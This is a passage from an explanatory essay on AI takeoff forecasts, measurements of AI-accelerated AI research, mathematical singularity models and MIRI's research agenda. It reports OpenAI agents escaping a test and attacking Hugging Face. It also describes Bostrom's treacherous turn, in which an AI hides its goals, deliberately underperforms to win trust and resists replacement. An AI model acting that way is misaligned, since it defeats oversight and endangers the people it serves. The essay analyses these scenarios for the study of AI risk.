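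Yudkowsky also doubted that imperfect AI would make the economy grow at anything like 19 percent a year. He thought regulation would keep AI out of many large industries, such as housing and medicine, until it was too capable for regulation to matter. His view is hard to test because he and Christiano both expected fairly ordinary years at first, and he expected the decisive difference to appear only near the end.

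Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that could be tested sooner. Christiano gave about an 8 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils, by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores by solving five of the six problems. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is modest evidence, and it concerns the pace of AI progress in mathematics, which could be faster than Christiano expected without any sudden jump.

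### Forecasts of an automated laboratory

Forecasters next turned to AI research itself, the first job whose automation would speed up AI's own progress. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents at a fictional American company speed up its progress on algorithms by 50 percent by early 2026. In March 2027 the company has an AI that writes code better than any person, and algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI. Superintelligence follows before the end of the year. The timetable assumes that AI takes over coding first and starts choosing experiments soon afterwards, and that a shortage of computers for testing ideas slows this process but doesn't stop it.

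AI 2027 took its title from a year its authors considered plausible, though most of them expected things to take longer. By late 2025, Kokotajlo was giving a date around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. At the end of that year, his group, the AI Futures Project, published a new model with three stages: the automation of coding, then of research judgement, and then an intelligence explosion. It put fully automated coding about three years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to help less before that point. During 2026, the group moved its dates earlier again.

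These models mostly describe a feedback loop in software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguished three loops. In the first, AI improves the algorithms that run on existing chips. In the second, AI designs better chips, which is slower because the chips must then be made and installed. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories and everything those factories need. The software loop could run inside one company within months. The third loop would involve many industries and countries and would start more gradually, though it could eventually become very fast.

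Given these distinctions, both of the futures debated in 2008 could happen. A software loop resembles Yudkowsky's single project, and a production loop resembles Hanson's accelerating economy. If the software loop soon ran out of improvements, the others could still continue.

### Altman's gentle version

On 10 June 2025 Altman published a short essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. It began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and he added that the approach to superintelligence had so far been much less weird than it seemed it should be (Altman, 2025). AI was already helping scientists, including those who build AI, and profits were paying for more computers. Altman called this a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. He expected the singularity to happen gradually, with each wonder becoming routine before the next arrived.

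Altman's essay changed the meaning of two old terms. Vinge had used the event horizon to mean the limit of what people could foresee, but Altman wrote that we were already past it and still made forecasts. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took it to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The metaphor fits the physics better than it may seem, because someone falling into a sufficiently large black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon. But they would also be unable to get out, which is hard to reconcile with calling the singularity gentle.

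OpenAI made a similar argument from experience in *AI progress and recommendations* (OpenAI, 2025), noting that computers had passed the popular version of the Turing test and daily life had mostly carried on. Both observations are true, but they are weak evidence about what would happen once AI could do research on its own successors, because passing a conversation test did not give it that ability.

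In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for stating his views openly, then accused him of trying to persuade people that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. Mowshowitz objected to the word "gentle". A gradual change can still end badly, and Altman's evidence was about pace rather than safety.

By July 2026 Altman was saying that the singularity had arrived, and Elon Musk wrote the same on X after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who was not persuaded. The agents had escaped to complete a task that people had set them, they had not chosen their own goals, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoided the word "singularity" but made a similar claim about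 the process. He wrote early in 2026 that AI was already speeding up the development of its successors and might be only a year or two from building them by itself.

Altman's "gentle singularity" resembles Christiano's slow takeoff, except that Christiano named a measurement that could prove him wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that people can treat each new ability as another sign that a gentle singularity has arrived. The companies' own measurements are a better guide than new abilities to whether a feedback loop is under way.

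### What the companies measure

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), people still set the priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' work.

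The company's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), followed on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents needed no human intervention to complete an estimated 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers also changed what they delegated during those months, so part of the rise may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

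These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't show that agents do 46 percent of OpenAI's research. Success also varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A project also consists of many tasks. If five had to succeed in a row, each with a 46 percent chance, agents would finish the project unaided only about 2 percent of the time.

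Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as one of several that the public could use to follow the pace of AI development. The figure is a share of work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46 percent, which is a success rate.

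Neither number measures how much faster AI is improving. The best evidence on that comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

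The estimate is less certain than it looks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, which are the easiest kind for AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about the cause.

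Progress can also double in speed without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on a similar index nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. AI agents could do very little research then, so they cannot have been the main reason. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the newer acceleration comes on top of the earlier one. It is unclear whether the two have different causes.

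### How much help would double progress?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

AI progress comes from more computing power and better software. If each normally contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computers matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allowed for easier ideas being used up sooner and settled on roughly ten times as much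 labour, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day, with a wide margin of error.

Anthropic's calculation had implied that doubling progress would take about a fortyfold speedup of researchers, but other estimates are much lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speedup would be enough and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around eight. Anthropic's staff now informally report about a twelvefold speedup, which is more than enough by the two lower estimates but far too little by Anthropic's. Such reports deserve some suspicion. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

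OpenAI's figures suggest that experiments may be a bottleneck. Grendel1209 (2026), in the pseudonymous LessWrong post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads the company's charts as showing that researchers changed about eight times as much code as before while the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. The writer takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should produce a similar acceleration. Agents may instead be helping researchers choose better experiments, which a count would miss. But if computing power limits experiments, extra labour will help less and less, as Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks implies. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but much of the analysis behind this is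 secret.

### What the evidence separates

| View | What it predicts | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | One project surges ahead once AI can improve itself | AI gives large partial help well before it can do the whole job; a later jump remains possible |
| Hanson, 2008 | Advances leak, and the whole economy speeds up together | Several companies remain close, but their best models and methods are increasingly secret |
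| Christiano, 2018 | Imperfect AI transforms the economy first | AI companies grow very quickly; world output does not |
| *AI 2027* | AI research speeds up before most of the economy | Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, largely because of AI by METR's estimate |
| Altman, 2025 | A gradual change that is already under way | Consistent so far, as it would be with many other results |

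The evidence counts most clearly against the idea that AI would contribute almost nothing to its own improvement until it suddenly contributed everything. The agents' share of the work has risen over months, and anyone the companies let in has been able to see the outcome. This favours Christiano's general picture of continuous progress over the simplest version of Yudkowsky's. It is weaker evidence for choosing between their views of what comes next, since a process can speed up gradually and then pass a threshold, as the Chicago reactor did.

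Christiano's economic prediction has not come true yet. The nearest thing to early evidence for it is the revenue of AI companies. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course, when he wrote, to grow eightfold in 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from adding two steady trends together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased. World output would have to grow about six times as fast as it does now for the four-year doubling to begin.

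The forecasters who focused on automated research have been the most accurate so far, although they doubted their own forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts METR's result several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project had moved its dates back because it expected less acceleration at this stage. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, the original scenario was more accurate on this point than the revised forecast.

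Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation, in which each acceleration brings the next one sooner, leads to superintelligence within a year. But a one-off doubling of the pace would look almost the same in data that cover only the past year. The data also fit a third explanation, in which 2026 is a temporary burst that ends when experiments run short of computers. During 2027, progress should speed up again if the first explanation is right, hold at twice the old rate if the second is, and slow down if the third is.

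Measuring the difference may be harder than it was in 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities AI needs for AI research and development are also becoming harder to measure. Public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, so measuring this depends on what companies disclose. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. In a securities filing in November, the company said that it might "imminently" reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

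## Can self-improving AI reach a singularity in the mathematical sense?

If the acceleration that Cotra extrapolated continued without limit, AI's abilities might become infinite on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in a real system, but the reason an equation eventually fails can indicate what would end the acceleration.

### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

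The best-known model is the speed explosion that Chalmers traced to Ray Solomonoff, in which computer speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in half a year, and so on. These figures come from Yudkowsky in 1996. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes them as a summary of "Solomonoff's law".

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a doubling time of four years and included the cost of the machines. His model has two equations:

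dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Spending at the rate R adds artificial researchers, and more of them as computers get cheaper. A larger community makes computers get cheaper faster. Solomonoff chose the constant a so that the original community would double x every four years.

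Whenever R is above zero, c becomes infinite at a finite date. If a year's budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price (R = 1), this takes about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21, a delay of only about 17 years.

Solomonoff's forecast used the middle budget. He guessed that forty years later, in 2025, the equivalent of 10,000 human scientists would cost $100 million, and that people would spend $10 million a year on more. He admitted that "infinity is a bit high", but thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the following eleven years. He also warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. His main doubt was whether new technologies would keep making computers cheaper. The model leaves out a problem Thorstad later stressed,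 which is that each improvement may take more research than the last.

### How much feedback does it take?

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) tested how strongly computer speed must depend on knowledge for speed to become infinite at a finite date. He first assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Speed then grows exponentially if people add knowledge at a steady pace, but becomes infinite at a finite date if computers add knowledge at a pace proportional to their speed. With computers adding the knowledge, speed still becomes infinite if it is proportional to the square of knowledge, but not if it is directly proportional to knowledge.

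Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the problem to a single equation, of the kind that economists now use:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of AI's ability, k sets the pace, and r describes how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. Growth is slower than exponential if r is below 1, and hyperbolic if r is above 1. When A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the solution for any r other than 1 is

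A = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r))

With r = 0.8, the expression in brackets is 2 after five years, and A is 2⁵, or 32. With r = 1, A is e⁵, or about 148. With r = 1.2, the expression in brackets falls to zero after exactly five years, and the power is −5, so A becomes infinite.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | Rate A(1 + log A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
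| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 | 595 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 | 190 million |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 | 2 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite | 10⁶⁴ |

The last column shows another of Moravec's examples, a small variation on growth at the rate A log A. This growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the growth rate grows exponentially, as in Kurzweil's chart of computers. However, A never reaches infinity. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred the A log A form in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge. Kurzweil could not see how anyone would get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

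A shrinking doubling time does not prove that a curve will reach infinity in a finite time. Doubling times also shrink in doubly exponential growth, but they eventually do so in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum of that series has no limit, unlike the sum of Yudkowsky's doubling times, which halve at each step.

A curve that reaches infinity also would not necessarily change the world sooner than one that doesn't. In the table, the doubly exponential curve is far ahead for nearly all of the five years, and the curve with r = 1.2 overtakes it only in the last ten-thousandth of a second.

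Ord gives a reason why growth might take the A log A form. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because a larger community offers more ideas to borrow, then their combined output is proportional to A log A. But he adds that even a little duplicated effort could prevent this.

### Where the exponent comes from

Many recent models derive r from the economics of research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that technology improves at the rate

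dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about half. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A lowers the percentage growth rate by about a quarter unless more researchers join. With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows down.

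AI could remove the limit on the number of researchers. Let A now stand for efficiency, so that a given amount of computing power, C, runs twice as many AI researchers when A doubles. If AI does all the research, then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, this is the earlier equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, because the extra labour more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. For example, r is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and 0.8 if the values are swapped.

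Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β instead, and many also call it r. The ratio is 1.5 in the first of these cases and about 0.67 in the second. It passes 1 exactly when the exponent does, but the two numbers otherwise differ, so putting a published estimate of the ratio straight into Moravec's equation is a mistake.

### What the data say about the ratio

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI's efficiency at fixed tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at the leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the two is 1.07.

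Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers to measure research effort in several fields of AI. Tadepalli lists their results with his own and with earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. The ranges do not all use the same confidence level.

| Study | Basis | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
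|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency and laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and it relies on papers about language as a measure of research effort. That measure is doubtful because it misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a design feature of today's language models that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader measure would grow more slowly, which would raise the estimate.

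Computing power is a more serious problem. The amount available for experiments grew very fast during the years these estimates cover, but in an explosion driven by software alone, it would stay roughly fixed while the number of AI researchers soared. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two-thirds of research output depends on computing power and one-third on labour. On that assumption, the relevant returns are only a third as large, and all of their estimates end up below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63. The size of this reduction is uncertain because nobody knows how much researchers could learn from small experiments if they had to.

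In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set the computing problem aside to see how fast progress could become. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months. In the model, software quality becomes infinite about two months later, although Chan and colleagues point out that real constraints would prevent this.

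A λ of 1.40 is strange, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Jones introduced λ to describe the opposite effect, where doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace. The estimate comes from human researchers, so it cannot be evidence for Solomonoff's idea that a large machine would be more productive than the same computing power in separate minds. He expected this because the machine's parts could share ideas far more fully than people can by talking. The high estimate may mean only that the model fits the data poorly.

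Tadepalli also questions whether a large number of mediocre researchers can replace a good one. Under Jones's equation, enough first-year students would do better AI research than the researcher who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore requires two kinds of progress. AI must keep learning to do tasks that only people could do before, because the remaining human work would otherwise slow research down. It must also become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, because a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

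In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, both kinds of progress were fast enough for an explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new systems, so it does not address Ho and Whitfill's objection.

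Other feedback loops might make up for weak returns in software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) added research in other sectors and the reinvestment of profits. In a simple simulation, a singularity occurred within six years when AI did all of the software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors.

### Generation time

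Ord raises an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on the value of r. In an equation such as dA/dt = kA^r, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In reality, somebody has to find the improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for an equation for continuous growth to work well. A generation of AI may take months or years, so the steps matter much more. If AI improves only once a year in the example with r = 1.2, A goes from 1 to 2, 4.3, 10, 26 and 76, so it reaches 76 after five years, when the continuous equation gives infinity. Growth still speeds up every year, but A stays finite because a finite number of finite steps cannot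 add up to infinity.

The Chicago reactor also shows how much generation time matters. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky notes that it would have doubled every tenth of a second if the reaction could have grown by the same factor per generation without the 0.6 percent of neutrons that are emitted late. The physicists could control the reactor because its growth depended on those late neutrons.

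To find out when infinity is possible, Ord lets every generation have its own length. If T₁ is the length of the first generation, T₂ the length of the second, and so on, his theorem is that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite.
- A eventually passes every finite level.

If the sum is infinite, A remains finite at any given date, because only a finite number of generations fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. If the sum is finite, infinitely many generations fit before a certain date, and A has passed every finite level by then.

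Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose that the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast, but the generation times have no finite sum, so A is finite at every date. Now suppose that the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The generation times have a finite sum, and the sum of the additions grows without bound, so A becomes infinite at a finite date. Yudkowsky's series meets both conditions because faster computers also shorten the wait for the next generation.

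Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can approach zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every generation took at least three months and doubled AI's efficiency, growth would settle at an exponential rate of sixteenfold a year, far faster than anything so far. In continuous models, only a narrow range of equations produces growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. In a model with fixed steps, such growth occurs whenever ability feeds back more than proportionally into further improvement, and Ord regards it as the default.

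He sketches an explosion in four phases. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Growth becomes exponential again once generations are about as short as they can be. It then levels off as AI approaches some limit.

The theorem does not show how short a generation can become, which is the most disputable part of the argument. Some loops are already quick. Developers can repeatedly improve a finished model without training a new one, and an AI can, in seconds, rewrite the software that connects it to its tools. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. He is probably right about the software, but it is harder to say how far repeated training of the same model could go.

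If Ord is right, an explosion is also harder to recognise in advance. Suppose AI improved by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, AI would grow as about e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date, though many people would assume that it was heading for infinity. Data from a limited period cannot show whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on what happens at levels that nobody has reached. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

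### What is growing?

All these models assume that a single number, A, can describe how good AI is. When A means efficiency, the equations describe a growing population of AI researchers who never become more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. Models in which intelligence grows require a scale to measure it, and researchers have not agreed on one.

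Some choices of scale don't affect whether a singularity occurs. If A becomes infinite, so does its logarithm, on the same date. Other choices can determine whether one occurs. Suppose that A is the average time an AI works before it makes a mistake. A approaches infinity as the AI's reliability approaches 100 percent, and becomes infinite at 100 percent. This is possible because it only means that the AI has stopped making mistakes at tasks of that kind. Ord compares this to the event horizon of a black hole, where the equations of 1916 contained an infinity that physicists later showed came from the choice of coordinates.

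METR's time horizon, a common measure of AI progress, has the same weakness. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Ord points out that the time horizon could become infinite while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. Tadepalli uses this measure to estimate how quickly AI gains new research abilities, so his more optimistic condition may be less reliable than it appears.

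The models also largely leave out work that extra researchers cannot speed up. In Jones's equation, an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes, but some experiments have to run for weeks and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. AI can test a change to a computer program quickly, while in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments, so an explosion in programming ability might leave other abilities far behind.

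Physical limits would eventually stop the growth. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers until they are as good as physics allows, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers until it has used up all the matter within reach. Hutter thinks today's computers are so far from these limits that the growth could still approximate a true singularity reasonably well. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information in the available training data. An explosion that reached one of these would stop well short of the most intelligent mind that physics allows, and explosions that began with different systems might stop at different levels.

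## How did beliefs about takeoff set the field's research priorities?

For roughly a decade after Yudkowsky gave up racing to build AI, the few people who worked full time on AI safety mostly did philosophy and mathematics, and ran hardly any experiments on existing AI systems. One reason was that many of them expected a takeoff too fast for anyone to correct mistakes, so they wanted a theory of safe AI before anyone built a system that could set off an intelligence explosion.

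### One mind, one attempt

Most of this reasoning is already in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for a book on global catastrophes published in 2008. He classified strategies for reducing risk according to how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects, a majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate, and a local strategy can succeed if a single group does its work well. He thought raising $100 million was hard but vastly easier than achieving a global political change.

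Whether a strategy for AI could work depended on how takeoff happened. If AIs improve slowly and no single one can do worldwide damage, it is enough for most of them to be friendly. Researchers can copy one another's successes, and governments can penalise careless developers. But if the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement outgrows everything else, the future depends on that AI alone. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect. His example was the human species, which he used again in his debate with Hanson. Such an effect makes a local strategy possible, since people have to get Friendly AI right in only one place, but they have to do it "on the first try".

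Even an AI that thinks very fast could be held back by the slow pace of physical work. Yudkowsky answered this objection with a scenario in which an AI designs proteins, has laboratories make and deliver them, and uses them to build nanotechnology within about a week. Like Vinge's prisoner, the AI would think a million times as fast as the people around it, so a week would give it ample time to plan. He admitted that he had made the scenario up and that a cleverer mind might find a better route. Narrow programs have since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, and laboratories worldwide use them, so at least one ability in his scenario reached many people before any superhuman mind existed.

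Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known form. After a chapter on how fast an intelligence explosion might be, Bostrom asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor or system to take control of the world. In the online reading group discussion *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one participant quoted an estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Christiano replied that even this would give it only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. The other participant thought an AI could steal what it lacked. Christiano thought it more likely that other people would confiscate the assets of such a dominant firm. He agreed that very fast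 change could produce a decisive advantage, but without such change he saw little reason "to think of AI as exceptional".

Bostrom thought people would "only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. He and Yudkowsky doubted, for different reasons, that testing the machine while it was still weak would help.

Yudkowsky told a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers had 200 photographs, half of them with tanks. They trained the network on 100, and it correctly classified the other 100. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance on new photographs. The pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, an AI's goals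 might pass every check its programmers can make, then fail once the AI can bring about situations the checks didn't cover. For example, a machine that had learned to value smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of them.

Bostrom described how an AI with unwanted goals might cooperate while it was weak, so that people would trust it and let it become stronger, and then act on its real goals once nobody could resist it. He called this the treacherous turn. Before that happened, people might have learned from years of experience with driverless trucks and military drones that more intelligent machines are safer, which would have been true until the AI turned. The AI might even malfunction on purpose to make the engineers who examined it trust their next design more.

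If tests on weak systems prove little and a strong system allows only one attempt, experiments cannot settle whether a design is safe. The strategy series *AI Risk and Opportunity* drew this conclusion in 2012, noting that people can't "try" several intelligence explosions and keep the best one. Yudkowsky also thought that the most powerful existing methods were the wrong ones to study, because neural networks were opaque and programs that evolved by trial and error didn't preserve their goals precisely. He feared that the field would develop mature methods that could only produce unfriendly AI, and would have to redo thirty years of work.

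Bostrom knew this position was awkward. His book opens with a fable in which a flock of sparrows goes looking for an owl to serve them. Two or three stay behind to work out how to tame owls, and find it extremely difficult without an owl to practise on.

### A mathematics of self-improvement

This reasoning determined the purpose of the institute that became MIRI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe caused by an intelligence explosion. In December 2014, MIRI released a technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, that broke this aim down into research problems. Its longest part, on highly reliable agents, covers how a machine should model a world that contains the machine itself, make decisions, and reason about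 mathematical facts it has not had time to work out. Shorter parts cover tolerating errors in a machine's design and machines that learn what people value.

The remaining problem is how a machine can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. MIRI called this "Vingean reflection", after Vernor Vinge. The machine can't predict its successor's actions, just as a weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's moves, so it has to approve the successor without knowing what it will do. Vinge had considered this unpredictability a limit on forecasting, and MIRI required any design to work despite it.

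Mathematical logic makes the problem surprisingly hard, as Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had explained in 2013. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor without checking every action, it needs to know, for any statement φ, that

if T proves φ, then φ is true.

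Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that a formal system T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can already prove φ. If T could prove this for every φ, it could therefore prove every φ, including the false ones. A machine that reasons in T can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation's system has to be weaker than the last. I. J. Good's chain of ever better designers would need a way around this limit.

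It is hard to imagine anyone choosing this problem unless they expected machines to redesign themselves, so the choice is some of the clearest evidence that the idea of an intelligence explosion directed actual research. But the problem depends on self-modification rather than speed, and it would be the same if every redesign took ten years. Soares and Fallenstein also had ordinary reasons for choosing their topics. They wanted tractable problems that few others were working on.

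A reader who had built prototypes commented on the LessWrong announcement, *MIRI's technical research agenda*. The reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before there was advanced AI to apply it to, which is the same difficulty the sparrows faced. The comment argued that safety and capability "must co-evolve", and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

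Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps in intelligence were likely, but his strategy did not require him to be sure. He argued that preparing for a sudden jump would still leave people better off if AI grew slowly, whereas a plan for slow growth would fail catastrophically if there was a jump. The second claim is sound, but the first depends on MIRI's theory being useful for whatever kind of AI people build. The theory suited machines that had exactly specified goals and proved things about their own designs. People built neural networks instead, and so far the theory has helped with those much less than Yudkowsky's argument implied.

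Even someone who expects a fast explosion need not put the machine's goals first. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from a similar expectation, but its proposals include spreading data centres across democratic countries and holding the people who control AI accountable. Yudkowsky had also assumed that success with Friendly AI would help to solve nearly every other problem, but Forethought expects some problems to arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence exists to solve them.

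### What a slower takeoff changed

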